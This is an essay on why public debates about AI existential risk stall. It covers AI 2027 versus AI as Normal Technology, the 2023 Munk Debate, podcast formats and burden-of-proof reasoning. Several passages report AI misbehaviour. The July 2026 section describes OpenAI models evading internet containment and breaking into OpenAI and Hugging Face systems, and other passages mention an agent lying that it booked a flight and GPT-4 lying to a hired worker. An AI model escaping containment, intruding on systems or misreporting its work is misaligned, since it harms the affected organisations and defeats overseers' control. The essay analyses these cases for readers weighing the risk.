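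Finally, debaters can use evidence from current systems to test earlier predictions. According to a comment in the forum discussion *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who expects slow progress, said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. This is much easier to check than a claim about superintelligence, although people can disagree about what counts as "fairly" general-purpose.

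### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

In April 2025, Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually as people learned to use them. The same month, a group including Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander published *AI 2027*. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) describes it as a scenario in which AI agents surpass humans at nearly every task within two years. In one of the scenario's endings, an AI that seems safely aligned brings cures and prosperity, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

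People from the two camps held a debate that year but ran out of time before they could properly discuss their cruxes, according to the blog post *On different worldviews*. In July 2025, some of them met for a two-day workshop and tried to find a strongly held disagreement about the near future but, to their surprise, couldn't. They published the results in the magazine Asterisk that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

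They began by defining "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people do, at least as well as the best humans, but faster and more cheaply. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, though the *AI 2027* side thought the change might begin somewhat earlier. They also agreed that if someone built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, things "would not be normal at all". Narayanan and Kapoor therefore accept an important conditional claim, though a weaker one than "everyone dies", and reject the forecast that usually comes with it.

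Both sides thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Neither side would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. These expectations are compatible because a system can do well on average and still sometimes fail badly, for instance by getting lost on a web page and then lying that it has bought the ticket. So a sceptic who mentions the failed booking and a proponent who mentions the test score may be describing the same system.

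They agreed on policy too. Alignment is unsolved, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and should not give current ones autonomous control of critical systems. Governments should build up their own expertise, independent auditors should examine leading models, and whistleblowers need stronger protection. All the authors considered a secret, rapid improvement in AI capabilities dangerous, including those who doubt that it will happen. But the Asterisk piece also lists serious disagreements:

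| Question | *AI 2027* authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| When will strong AGI arrive? | More likely than not within ten years | Not soon |
| What do high benchmark scores show? | Some are important evidence that AI may soon automate AI research | Little about real jobs, many of which humans will do better for at least 50 years |
| What happens if AI automates AI research? | Progress speeds up dramatically | Outside limits, such as a lack of real-world data, may hold it back |
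| Can other controls make up for poor alignment? | Only while systems are fairly weak | They will help to manage the effects |

Most of these disagreements depend on whether strong AGI can be developed in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a system will have to learn from use in the real world, which takes time however clever the system is. A system that designs aircraft, for example, still has to wait for test flights. *AI 2027* predicts that automated research will overcome such obstacles quickly. In a passage quoted in the joint piece, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that "our whole thesis might be wrong", and that this is more likely if AI systems begin to improve themselves.

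This result is unusually clear, and it came from people who had time to work on it together, but it didn't bring the two views much closer. A guide to Narayanan and Kapoor's position in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, explains why a "middle ground" with *AI 2027* is hard to find. One of its headings states that it is hard to understand one worldview when you are committed to another.

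Events in 2026 have already cast doubt on some of the shared expectations. Both sides thought AI might master ARC-AGI-3, among other tests, by 2027 or 2028. When ARC Prize released it in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%, but six months later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% even on the standard harness. Both sides also expected that AI would not be able to discover new science independently by early 2029. By October 2026, Alexander was crediting an unreleased OpenAI model with solving Navier–Stokes, a mathematical problem about the flow of fluids. Mathematics needs no experiments, so this doesn't refute the expectation, but it makes it look much less safe, and the sceptics and the proponents may have made the same mistake.

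### Forecasts that failed

AI systems change so quickly that a sceptic's example can be out of date within a year. In 2022 Gary Marcus pointed out that GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add one. Alexander recalls that he predicted larger models would overcome such failures and Pinker guessed they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023, by Alexander's account, Pinker noted that AI could not tell that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". According to IT之家, Pinker has since admitted that he underestimated how capable language models would become. The observations about GPT-3 and its successor were accurate, but they were poor evidence about what the same methods would produce at a larger scale.

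People who expect rapid progress have missed dates too. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, who first described how machines might improve themselves in an "intelligence explosion", thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Second Thoughts reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, named "AGI" among the things he was excited about for 2025 but didn't clearly predict it for that year. OpenAI did not announce the "AGI era" until September 2026.

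The *AI 2027* team also moved its forecasts back by two to four years between April and November 2025. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI went from 2028 to 2030, Eli Lifland's from 2031 to 2035, and Thomas Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. People should revise their forecasts when they change their minds, but changes this large within seven months also show how uncertain such dates are.

These dates have also been misunderstood. In November 2026, while discussing Alexander's estimate of the chance of extinction, Pinker pointed out that 2027, the scenario's "modal (most likely) year", was only about six weeks away. But 2027 was the most likely year for strong AGI to arrive, not for extinction. In the passage Pinker quotes from the scenario, the killing happens in mid-2030.

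Pinker did mention that the authors' medians were later, which matters more than it may seem. The mode is the most likely year, while the median is the year by which the event has a 50% chance of happening. Suppose someone gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029, and spreads the other 55% thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the chance by the end of 2029 is 45%, so the median falls in 2030 or later. The authors are partly to blame for the confusion, since they named a scenario after the mode, and most readers will have taken 2027 as the year the authors expected.

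### The July incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were running with reduced safeguards when they got around the controls that kept them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and that OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that they were its own.

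Newton quotes sceptics who told him that the affair was a marketing stunt, or that the models were only copying stories about hackers. The first explanation is hard to believe, since the company had lost control of its models and they had broken into a business partner. The second may be partly true, but the break-in still happened.

A much better reply is that the incident doesn't show an uncontrollable system. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, counts about 17,600 recovered actions over roughly four and a half days, but argues that they "do not make a rogue AI". Dubach distinguishes what the models did from what the surrounding system allowed them to do. OpenAI chose to test the models on cyberattacks, reduced their safeguards and built the containment that failed. It could have made each of these choices differently, and people stopped the attack once they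 knew about it. A sceptic can accept every fact about the attack and conclude that companies need better security and closer supervision. Similarly, a high benchmark score shows that a system can do something, but doesn't show that people can't stop it.

Proponents can answer that human carelessness and poorly controlled models can both be part of the explanation. OpenAI was responsible for the test, but by its own account the models' actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks. According to Singal, OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it. A company that needs its victim to tell it what its models are doing has little reason to be confident that it would catch more capable ones in time. The attack is also awkward for both camps in the Asterisk piece, because they had agreed that AI would not be able to operate on its own for long periods before strong AGI, and four and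 a half days is arguably a long period for a computer program.

How much the incident should change someone's mind depends on how likely it was under each view. Suppose that, at the start of 2026, the proponents' view implied an 80% chance of an incident like this within the year, and the sceptics' view implied 40%, since sceptics who think AI companies are careless would also expect accidents. The incident then doubles the odds that the proponents are right. Someone who had given the proponents' view a 10% chance of being right should raise that to about 18%, taking the view more seriously but still thinking it is probably wrong.

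Proponents who argue from the July attack to a system that nobody can stop must also assume that AI will get better at evading control faster than people get better at keeping it. Companies could help test this assumption by reporting how often models break their limits with full safeguards on, and how long people take to notice. If detection times keep falling as the models improve, the sceptics' interpretation of the July attack will look better, but if they rise, it will be much harder to blame the next incident on a badly run test.

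## Changing the question on stage

Two debaters can mean the same thing by "intelligence", have the same systems in mind, and still answer different questions. At the Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023, all four debaters started from the same motion, "AI research and development poses an existential threat." Bengio and Tegmark defended it, and LeCun and Mitchell opposed it. The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, had interviewed all four beforehand, and The Hub (2023) published the transcripts. He told Mitchell that the organisers had deliberately set a high bar by using "existential" to mean the end of human civilisation or damage it could never recover from.

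Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, later listed five ways in which the two sides talked past each other. Byrnes sides with the proponents and puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within 50 years above 10%, but he also criticises his own side. The question asked was always whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. In his account, the speakers kept answering others:

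| Question answered instead | Who answered it |
|---|---|
| Will people make AI safe in time? | Mainly LeCun |
| When will dangerous AI arrive, and will language models lead to it? | All four debaters and the moderator |
| Which side sounds more sensible? | Both sides |
| What should governments do? | All four debaters and the moderator |
| Which AI problems deserve attention? | Mainly Mitchell |

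### A danger that people expect to deal with

LeCun told Griffiths that making AI safe is "just another engineering problem". He said that asking for safe human-level AI today is like asking for safe turbojets in 1930, before anyone had built one. He expected engineers to start with systems much less intelligent than people, run them on computers they could switch off, and make them smarter step by step. If safety turned out to be impossible, he said, "we're just not going to build it".

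This is a forecast that includes everything people will do to prevent a catastrophe. Tegmark and Bengio were arguing that people must acknowledge the danger before they can prevent it. Byrnes compares the two positions to two views of fire in a city. A visitor can say that fires hardly ever spread from street to street, while the fire chief thinks about that possibility all day. Both are right, since the fire chief's work is largely why fires rarely spread.

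Someone might put the risk at 30% if developers make no special effort to reduce it and at 1% with the effort they are likely to make. That person could honestly vote either way on the Toronto motion. Surveys can reduce this ambiguity by stating the condition. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard, asked about extinction or severe disempowerment resulting from "unimpeded" AI development. That wording excludes a ban, but people still have to guess how much safety work companies would do.

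Byrnes doubts that this confusion mattered much in Toronto. The two sides also disagreed about whether the effort would succeed. LeCun said he had a potential solution, "which we haven't built. So we don't know if it works." A few sentences later, he said he wasn't worried because he had a solution. Byrnes has studied LeCun's proposal and expects it to produce human-level AIs that pursue their own interests with no regard for people. He thinks this is probably the main reason they disagree.

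LeCun's answer about malicious users depends on the same point. He expects good people to have more powerful AI than bad people because they are more numerous and better funded. But this advantage doesn't help if nobody knows how to make a powerful AI obey its owner.

They also disagreed about whether people would stop if they had to. LeCun gave the example of nuclear-powered cars and rockets, which people seriously considered in the 1950s and then gave up as too dangerous. Tegmark agreed that restraint is possible and praised biologists for deciding not to clone humans. But he said that drug companies had also asked everyone to trust them, until scandals led governments to demand proof of safety. He thought commercial pressure had already led AI developers to ignore old advice against connecting powerful systems to the internet or teaching them to write code.

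LeCun's example of nuclear cars shows that people sometimes abandon a dangerous technology, but nobody was making a fortune from them. A better test would be whether people abandon a product that earns its maker billions and seems safe until it fails badly.

### Dates and language models

The motion didn't specify a date or a kind of AI, but much of the debate was about both. Tegmark and Bengio thought superhuman AI might arrive in five to twenty years, partly because of what language models could already do. LeCun gave similar dates for human-level AI but expected it to come from other methods, including his own. Mitchell thought neither language models nor LeCun's research would produce dangerous AI in the foreseeable future.

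Byrnes found these exchanges vague and irrelevant to the motion. He points out that if astronomers discovered a giant meteor that would hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat.

That is convincing for a century, but not for an unlimited period. The Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in roughly a billion years, but hardly anyone calls it a threat. Mitchell told Griffiths that she couldn't possibly say what AI would be like in 500 years, but that present systems have no agency or desires of their own. She was answering whether there is a threat now or soon, which is a natural way to read "poses". The organisers could have avoided the problem by putting a date in the motion.

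Byrnes complains more about his own side here than about the other. He thought Bengio came close to conceding that only people who expect superhuman AI within 20 years have reason to worry. Bengio had been clearer in his interview, where he said people needed to start work whether superhuman AI was three years away or thirty. He gave climate change as an example of how slowly people respond.

At least one sympathetic listener confused the two questions. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, originally wrote that Bengio put the existential risk at 10% to 50%. Bengio wrote in to explain that the figure was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

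LeCun's view of language models also supports the proponents more than it may seem to. He told Griffiths that these models are "intrinsically unsafe" and bet that they would disappear within five years (by June 2028). He did not believe that making them bigger would lead to human-level intelligence, but said that if it did, the resulting systems would be unsafe too. This is an argument for the motion if a listener expects language models to reach that level. An audience that hears only that language models are a dead end will probably be reassured.

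Byrnes agrees with Mitchell that language models are a dead end, but he still thinks the risk is high. He would try to persuade her that nobody should be 99% sure that any particular advance in AI is more than 30 years away. In 1993 deep learning, the method behind today's AI, was obscure, and people boasted about home computers with eight megabytes of memory. Researchers are also trying many approaches besides language models, so the failure of one approach wouldn't rule out the rest. He also thinks nobody should be 99% sure that the advance will come within 30 years. Thirty years is not too far ahead to think about, he argues, because people already plan that far ahead for climate change, city infrastructure and retirement.

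### Arguments by association

Byrnes also accuses both sides of arguing by "vibes". He recommends Scott Alexander's essay *Ethnic Tension and Meaningless Arguments*, on how debaters can leave an audience feeling good or bad about something without establishing anything about it. He thinks the four speakers mostly gave real reasons, but in a way that also made their own side look wise or the other side look foolish.

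The interviews contain many examples. LeCun dismissed as "science fiction" the idea that a machine might surpass human intelligence the instant someone switches it on. Mitchell called it great marketing to say your AI is powerful enough to destroy humanity. Tegmark compared people who dismiss the risk to the characters who ignore an approaching comet in the film *Don't Look Up*, and he compared AI companies to tobacco companies.

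One way to judge such a remark is to remove the comparison and see what claim is left. Without the tobacco comparison, Tegmark's claim is that companies tend to understate the dangers of what they sell. That is a good reason to want outside inspectors, but makers of harmless products also ask people to trust them. Mitchell's remark is a reason to doubt a company's boasts, but not to doubt Bengio, a university professor with no such product to sell. LeCun's claim that progress will be gradual, giving engineers time to correct their mistakes, holds up best.

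A reader of von Wendt's post suggested that Tegmark or Bengio could have replied, "Sci-fi risks? You mean, like, nuclear weapons in the 1930s?" The audience would probably have liked this, but it shows only that some science fiction comes true.

News stories can also work by association. Mitchell told Griffiths about a *New York Times* report that GPT-4 had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs, and had lied to the worker. When she looked into it, she found that GPT-4 could not access the web. A person had typed everything in and had suggested using TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. Mitchell was right to object, because the newspaper's version suggests that GPT-4 schemed by itself.

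Her correction weakens the story, but not the argument from instrumental convergence that Bengio gave Griffiths, which doesn't rely on it.

### From the danger to the remedy

According to Byrnes, all four debaters and the moderator often switched to discussing which policies would be good or bad, and nobody seemed to notice. He thinks people should first ask whether the risk exists and then what to do about it. But in public, many people hear "this is a big problem" as "the government should probably ban it". Byrnes considers alcoholism a big problem but doesn't want Prohibition back. He also considers AI a very big risk, but in 2023 he was weakly against a proposed ban on large training runs, the computations that produce new AI models.

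Unlike Byrnes, who accepts the danger but opposes a ban, Mitchell rejected the motion but told Griffiths that she was "very optimistic" about governments' efforts to regulate AI. A vote on the motion is therefore a poor guide to what the voter wants governments to do.

The speakers still had reasons to mix the two questions. A few months earlier Tegmark had helped lead a public call for a pause in AI development, so the audience could easily take a vote for the motion as support for a pause. A sceptic who thought the risk small but real might hesitate to admit it.

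LeCun, in von Wendt's summary, argued that too much caution would stifle innovation and deprive people of AI's benefits. Mitchell had told Griffiths that talk of human extinction could be harmful. Both may be right, and these are reasons to be careful about what people say and do. But a claim can be true even if believing it has bad effects, just as a patient can be ill even if the diagnosis would cause panic.

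The organisers could have held two votes, one on the danger and one on a pause. People who shared Byrnes's view could then have voted yes on the first and no on the second, and LeCun would have had an obvious place for his argument about innovation.

### Which problems deserve attention

In both her opening and closing statements, Mitchell suggested that talk of existential risk is a dangerous distraction from problems that AI is already causing, such as misinformation and bias. Byrnes objects that by this reasoning everything distracts from everything else, and we could equally complain that climate change distracts from obesity. He adds that the present and future problems overlap, and that the argument assumes the motion is false, because a 10% chance of extinction would deserve attention even if it distracted from other serious problems.

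As a commenter pointed out, Byrnes's first objection is too hasty. Suppose a government spent billions to rescue one man from Mars while neglecting cheaper ways to save many more people. Critics would be right to call this a bad use of money, and the government couldn't defend it by saying that the world has many problems.

Attention is scarce too. If a parliamentary committee has two days for AI and spends both on extinction, it won't hear from people who study biased hiring software. Those people lose status as well as time, because the committee has treated someone else as the expert on what matters. Byrnes later accepted part of this argument, suggesting that promoting a cause also raises the status of the people associated with it, and that status is as limited as charitable money. He thinks most people care far more about status than about how philanthropists divide their budgets.

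He still thinks that anyone who wants to set priorities has to estimate the risk. A 10% chance of eight billion deaths means an average of 800 million deaths, while a one-in-a-billion chance means an average of eight. Mitchell's ranking is hard to defend if the first estimate is right but easy to defend if the second is, so the debate returns to the probability, the subject of the motion.

Mitchell could answer that the size of a problem isn't enough to set priorities either, because it also matters what an extra hour of work would achieve. If an engineer can fix a biased hiring program this month, and nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, the hiring program may deserve the next hour even if the other problem is much bigger. A proponent could reply that the lack of a known solution is a good reason to look for one. This would have been a worthwhile debate, but it needed its own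 motion.

The same quarrel often divides people who work on "AI ethics" (usually harms such as bias and misinformation) from people who work on "AI safety" (usually loss of control and catastrophe). In *Views on AI aren't binary – they're plural* (2023), Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas argue that this division into two camps doesn't accurately describe what people think.

The Toronto speakers are a good example. Bengio, who argued for the motion, told Griffiths that malicious or misguided users were among his main worries. Mitchell, who argued against it, considered malicious users the only plausible route to a catastrophe, though she expected society's many layers of protection to stop them. Tegmark warned about machines replacing workers and decision-makers, a familiar subject in AI ethics.

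Some of the technical work also overlaps. Byrnes thinks that harmful social media recommendations and AI systems that escape control are both harder to prevent because people can't easily see how large trained models reach their outputs. A bank investigating why its model refuses loans to one district needs some of the same tools as a laboratory investigating why its agent broke a rule. More money for those tools could help with both problems, whereas money for retraining workers would do little about loss of control.

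### What the vote showed

Before the debate, 67% of the audience voted for the motion and 33% against, and 92% said that they might change their minds. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. Von Wendt initially found a result of 61% to 39%. A comment under his post gives the later tally as 64% to 36% and describes it as a 4% gain for the sceptics, and Global Nerdy also reports a 4% gain. The organisers' results page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), gives a swing of 3 points and names the sceptics as the winners. Rounding may explain why the reported gains differ. For example, a fall from 67.4% to 63.6% is nearly 4 points, but the rounded figures, 67% and 64%, are 3 points apart.

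Very little persuasion could produce such a result. If one person in ten on each side switched for no reason, the proponents would lose 6.7 points, gain 3.3 and finish at 63.6%, which would reproduce the published result. The side that starts with more supporters has more of them to lose, so a contest decided by the swing tends to favour the side that starts behind.

The email vote is another problem, because nobody outside the organisation knows how many people replied. If 60% of those who first voted yes and 69% of those who first voted no answered the email, the result would change from 67–33 to 64–36 without anyone changing their mind.

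But the small swing doesn't show that few people changed their minds either. If 20% of the audience had moved towards the sceptics and 17% towards the proponents, the swing would still be 3 points. Von Wendt suspects that the real shift was larger, since a show of hands among people seated behind the stage looked almost like a tie, though they may not have been typical of the whole audience.

The swing also does not show whose arguments were better. One reader of von Wendt's post thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points but still moved towards Bengio, mainly because the sceptics had told this reader nothing new.

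The Harvard study used a better method. It gave the same survey before and after the event and matched the answers of 89 people, so any change could not be due to different people replying. Their median estimate of the risk afterwards was 70%. But they had chosen to attend an event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with a talk by Soares, who co-wrote the book. Without a comparison group of similar people who didn't attend, the survey can't show how long any change lasted or how the event would affect other people.

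### What the format rewards

Two people can easily oppose a broad motion for incompatible reasons. LeCun thought human-level AI could arrive fairly soon and that engineers would make it obedient. Mitchell thought talk of superintelligence was unfounded speculation, according to *Munk Debate on AI*, whose author would have liked a second sceptic who, like LeCun, thought people could easily make AGI safe.

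If LeCun is right about the dates, Mitchell's main reassurance fails, but both arguments counted against the motion in the vote. This is fair, but we can't tell from the result which step of the proponents' argument the audience doubted.

Von Wendt speculates that the difference even helped the sceptics, because LeCun may have looked moderate next to Mitchell, who dismissed the whole danger. For future debates, von Wendt suggests pairing Bengio with someone like Yudkowsky, so that Bengio looks like the moderate. This might well win votes, but it wouldn't improve Bengio's arguments.

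The speakers also had little time. Each gave a six-minute opening statement and a brief rebuttal. The four then shared about 40 minutes of open discussion, or at most ten minutes each, before their closing statements. Saying that AI has no will of its own takes a few seconds, but a good answer takes longer because it has to explain why a machine without feelings could still have a reason to resist being switched off. A speaker who gives that answer has to leave out something else.

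Short turns can also make a considered opinion look like ignorance. LeCun knew the argument about instrumental goals from his 2019 exchange with Russell about the coffee-fetching robot, and had rejected it. But von Wendt thought neither LeCun nor Mitchell seemed very familiar with instrumental goals.

LeCun also seems not to have told the audience that his plan for controllable AI was speculative, though he had said so plainly in the interview. One viewer, a sceptic about AI doom who thought LeCun did well, felt that this omission misled the audience a little. The same viewer criticised Tegmark for relying on authority and for repeatedly asking his opponents for probabilities, which may be normal among people who study AI risk but can annoy others.

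In the interviews, Griffiths had asked the speakers which of the other side's arguments they found most credible. Mitchell named the danger from malicious users. LeCun named the problem of designing AI for safety and said he had given it a lot of thought. Tegmark didn't name one. He said he was encouraged that more researchers and company heads were taking the risk seriously. A frank answer to this question is one of the quickest ways to find out where two people disagree, but on stage, in front of voters, it helps the other team.

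### Doom Debates

Liron Shapira hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and argues the proponents' case on it himself. In June 2026 he tried a format that avoids one of the problems in Toronto. Attendees at LessOnline, a conference in Berkeley, challenged him one at a time, with separate challenges to each of his three claims (on dates, alignment and what follows even if alignment works). A challenger who doubts the dates can't easily drift into alignment, and listeners know which claim the two are discussing.

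But the audience also voted on when to replace a challenger, which pressures challengers to be interesting quickly. Wolfram and Yudkowsky talked for nearly three hours before they connected over how AI systems learn, and an audience with a vote might have removed Wolfram long before that.

The show also needs viewers. Shapira has offered to devote a whole episode to anyone who pays $10,000, and has talked about raising the same amount to bring Yudkowsky back because "it's good content for us". His producer joked that they would need "a sacrificial lamb" to debate him. Shapira says he publishes the debates he records, with one exception that he remembers, a conversation with an unknown opponent that he thought nobody would care to watch. A podcast has good reasons to avoid boring its listeners, but doing so could also keep out slow, careful objections.

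### The $10,000 debate

In May 2026 someone paid $10,000 to debate Yudkowsky. In *Doom Debates!*, Shapira (2026) describes the challenger as an "anonymous AI director". The challenger's username was a string of letters and numbers beginning with 47. An escrow service held the money, which Yudkowsky would receive just for turning up. Shapira moderated the debate and posted it on his personal YouTube channel rather than on *Doom Debates*.

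In *Who Paid $10,000 to Debate Yudkowsky?*, Shapira (2026) thought that Yudkowsky did not need the money but wanted challengers to have a way to show they were serious. A fee discourages people who would waste his time for fun, unless they are rich. But it doesn't select for people with good arguments, and it excludes many who have them. A graduate student who had found a real flaw in Yudkowsky's reasoning probably couldn't afford to pay.

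Before the recording, Shapira and his producer spent more than ten minutes of a livestream on the event without mentioning a motion. They guessed at the challenger's identity from a screenshot of his phone, admired a poster that Shapira had made with an image generator, and discussed the challenger's prediction that Shapira would refuse to publish the result.

The debate itself also seems to have lacked a settled question. One viewer had an AI model write a commentary from an automatic transcript, which is an unreliable basis for judging who won. By that account, the challenger announced at the start that he forfeited, then moved between three complaints: that Yudkowsky's warnings might incite violence against AI researchers, that he does not understand language models, and that nobody can predict the future confidently enough to make his claims. Yudkowsky repeatedly condemned violence. If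 the commentary is accurate, the first complaint, much like Mitchell's worry in Toronto, was about the effects of a warning, so Yudkowsky could agree with the challenger about violence without changing his estimate of the danger from AI.

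## Who has to prove what

When nobody can settle whether AI will cause a catastrophe, each side tends to think it wins by default. Sceptics say that an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and that people have often predicted disaster from new technology and been wrong. Proponents say that whoever builds a possibly lethal technology must show it is safe. In a discussion that Digital Watch's *Town Hall* summarises, Tegmark argued that AI should face binding safety standards like any other industry.

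The scares that did not come true are evidence, but a biased sample, since nobody would be left to record an extinction scare that came true. Some also did not come true because people took them seriously. For example, computers mostly kept working on 1 January 2000 after programmers had spent years correcting how software stored dates.

The proponents' rule has a different problem, which is that it amounts to a ban for now. A drug company can run a trial, and regulators have settled how much proof is enough, but nobody has designed a trial that would show a superintelligence to be safe. The Statement on Superintelligence, which Tegmark's institute released in October 2025, openly calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely, along with strong public support.

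### Three burdens

People in this debate confuse three burdens of proof: showing that a claim merits study, justifying a restriction, and showing that the claim is true. Suppose a walker reports a crack in a dam. The report is enough to justify sending an engineer. If the engineer puts the chance of a collapse this week at one in twenty, officials may be right to evacuate the valley, even though the dam will probably hold. Anyone who announces that the dam is going to collapse needs much better evidence than that.

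People can sometimes justify a restriction even when the claim behind it is probably false. But they also have to show that the restriction would help and do more good than harm. For example, certainty that a dam will collapse doesn't justify banning fishing in the reservoir, because the ban wouldn't prevent the collapse.

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* commits Yudkowsky and Soares to proving it true. The reviewer in *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* became more worried about existential risk but wrote that the book "definitely did not convince me". For this reader, the book failed to prove its title but did show that the danger merits study. One commenter who shares Yudkowsky's pessimism thinks this reaction is about right. The book is a short introduction for the public, and the commenter believes a non-expert who finishes it as pessimistic as Yudkowsky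 and Soares has made a mistake.

Sceptics confuse the burdens of proof when they treat a failure to prove extinction as a reason to leave AI companies alone. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that Yudkowsky and Soares have very little evidence, and concludes that their ideas are "a poor basis for understanding reality or guiding public policy". The weakness of the evidence may be enough to support the conclusion about reality, but the conclusion about policy also depends on what a policy would cost and how small a risk would justify it.

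Proponents make the reverse move. In *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, S.K. answers the essay almost line by line, and near the end imagines a superintelligence with a 20% chance of committing genocide and an 80% chance of establishing a utopia. S.K. argues that nobody should build it until the chance of genocide is negligible. Most people would probably agree, but the 20% is an assumption, and Mechanize Work had complained that proponents lack evidence for such figures.

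The burden of proof also affects how much evidence an extraordinary claim needs. Suppose someone initially gives AI catastrophe one chance in 1,000. Evidence that is ten times more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't would raise this to about 1%. To reach 50%, the evidence would have to be about a thousand times more likely. A sceptic who waits to be convinced that the catastrophe will happen needs the stronger evidence, although the weaker evidence may be enough to justify acting.

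### How likely the danger has to be

Let p be the chance of a catastrophe if nobody acts, L the loss it would cause, C the cost of acting, and r the fraction of the risk that acting removes. People who act pay C for certain and still face the rest of the risk:

```
expected loss without acting:   p × L
expected loss with acting:      C + p × (1 − r) × L
acting pays when:               p > C / (r × L)
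```

If C is 1, L is 1,000 and r is 0.1, the threshold is 1 / (0.1 × 1,000), or 1%. At that threshold, someone who is 98% sure AI won't cause a catastrophe should still want to act.

Two people can agree on p and L and still reach opposite conclusions. Suppose Dora, Emil and Farah all put p at 2% and L at 1,000:

| | C | r | Threshold | Should they act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 1 | 0.1 | 1% | Yes |
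| Emil | 5 | 0.1 | 5% | No |
| Farah | 1 | 0.02 | 5% | No |

Emil thinks the measure is more expensive than Dora does, and Farah thinks it is less effective. Dora may assume that neither takes the danger seriously and spend the evening presenting evidence for it, though both already agree with her about how large it is.

Something similar may have happened in November 2026, when Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called for a pause in training the most advanced AI systems. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, said a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". Hodak's objection is about C, and he could make it whatever he thought of p. Hendrycks could answer it by explaining how inspectors would enforce a pause without watching everyone, but not by citing more evidence that AI is dangerous.

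Tegmark's debate with the policy analyst Dean Ball about banning superintelligence also went well beyond p. In the chapter list for Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs Dean Ball*, P(doom) takes up about five minutes, while national security, China and the AI race take up nearly nineteen. These subjects affect both C and r. If a pause in one country let less careful developers elsewhere take the lead, it could increase the risk, which would make r negative. In that case, no value of p would justify the pause.

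By the same formula, a claim can merit study without justifying a restriction. A research programme might cost a thousandth as much as the restriction in the first example and remove only 1% of the risk. Its threshold would be 0.01%, so someone who puts p at 0.1% should pay for the research and oppose the restriction.

Critics distrust the formula when L is enormous. With L at a million, the threshold in the first example drops to 0.001%. If L includes everyone who might live in the next billion years, the threshold drops so low that nobody could tell whether p is above it. The conclusion then depends almost entirely on L, and people can make L as large as they like. Someone could claim that church bells will one day wake a creature that destroys a trillion inhabited planets. Silencing the bells would take little effort, and nobody can prove that the chance is zero, so by the formula we should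 silence them. But someone else could claim with equal evidence that only the bells keep the creature asleep.

This is a good objection to anyone who combines a tiny probability with an enormous loss. It is much weaker against proponents such as Byrnes, who puts the probability above 10% and can make his case by counting only people alive today.

Some sceptics have a p so low that the size of L does matter. Commenting on Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader gave a less than 0.001% chance that any AI agent would, within ten years, have more power than all other agents and humans combined. The reader admitted that this number was a guess, but pointed out that even Elon Musk's fortune of $765 billion was only about half a per cent of the value of all listed companies. Another reader replied that early humans were more intelligent than other animals without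 being more powerful than all of them together, until one further gain in intelligence let *Homo sapiens* wreak havoc across the globe. If power can increase that suddenly, Musk's fortune is a poor guide to how much an AI agent could gain.

### The charge that nobody can test the argument

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run Mechanize, an AI company that aims to automate work, and they open their essay by noting that critics say this work will destroy the world. They would probably lose their business if governments accepted Yudkowsky's conclusion. That is a reason to check their claims carefully, but it doesn't refute them. Yudkowsky and Soares also have a financial interest in the debate, since they are selling a book.

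Barnett and colleagues read the book as claiming that AIs trained by methods like today's will develop preferences very different from ours and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. They say the main chapter on this claim contains a fictional dialogue between two aliens, a series of scenes about an invented AI company, and "effectively zero empirical research". *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* makes a similar complaint about the book and *AI 2027*, whose story most readers probably accept or reject without examining the forecasting models behind it.

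Barnett and colleagues want the theory to make predictions about systems that come before a hostile superintelligence. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from an actual one. But if the theory makes predictions only about machines nobody has built, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable", meaning that nothing anyone can observe now would count against it.

Barnett and colleagues think Yudkowsky and Soares avoid such tests by explaining away good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares say a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals because its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office could be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence.

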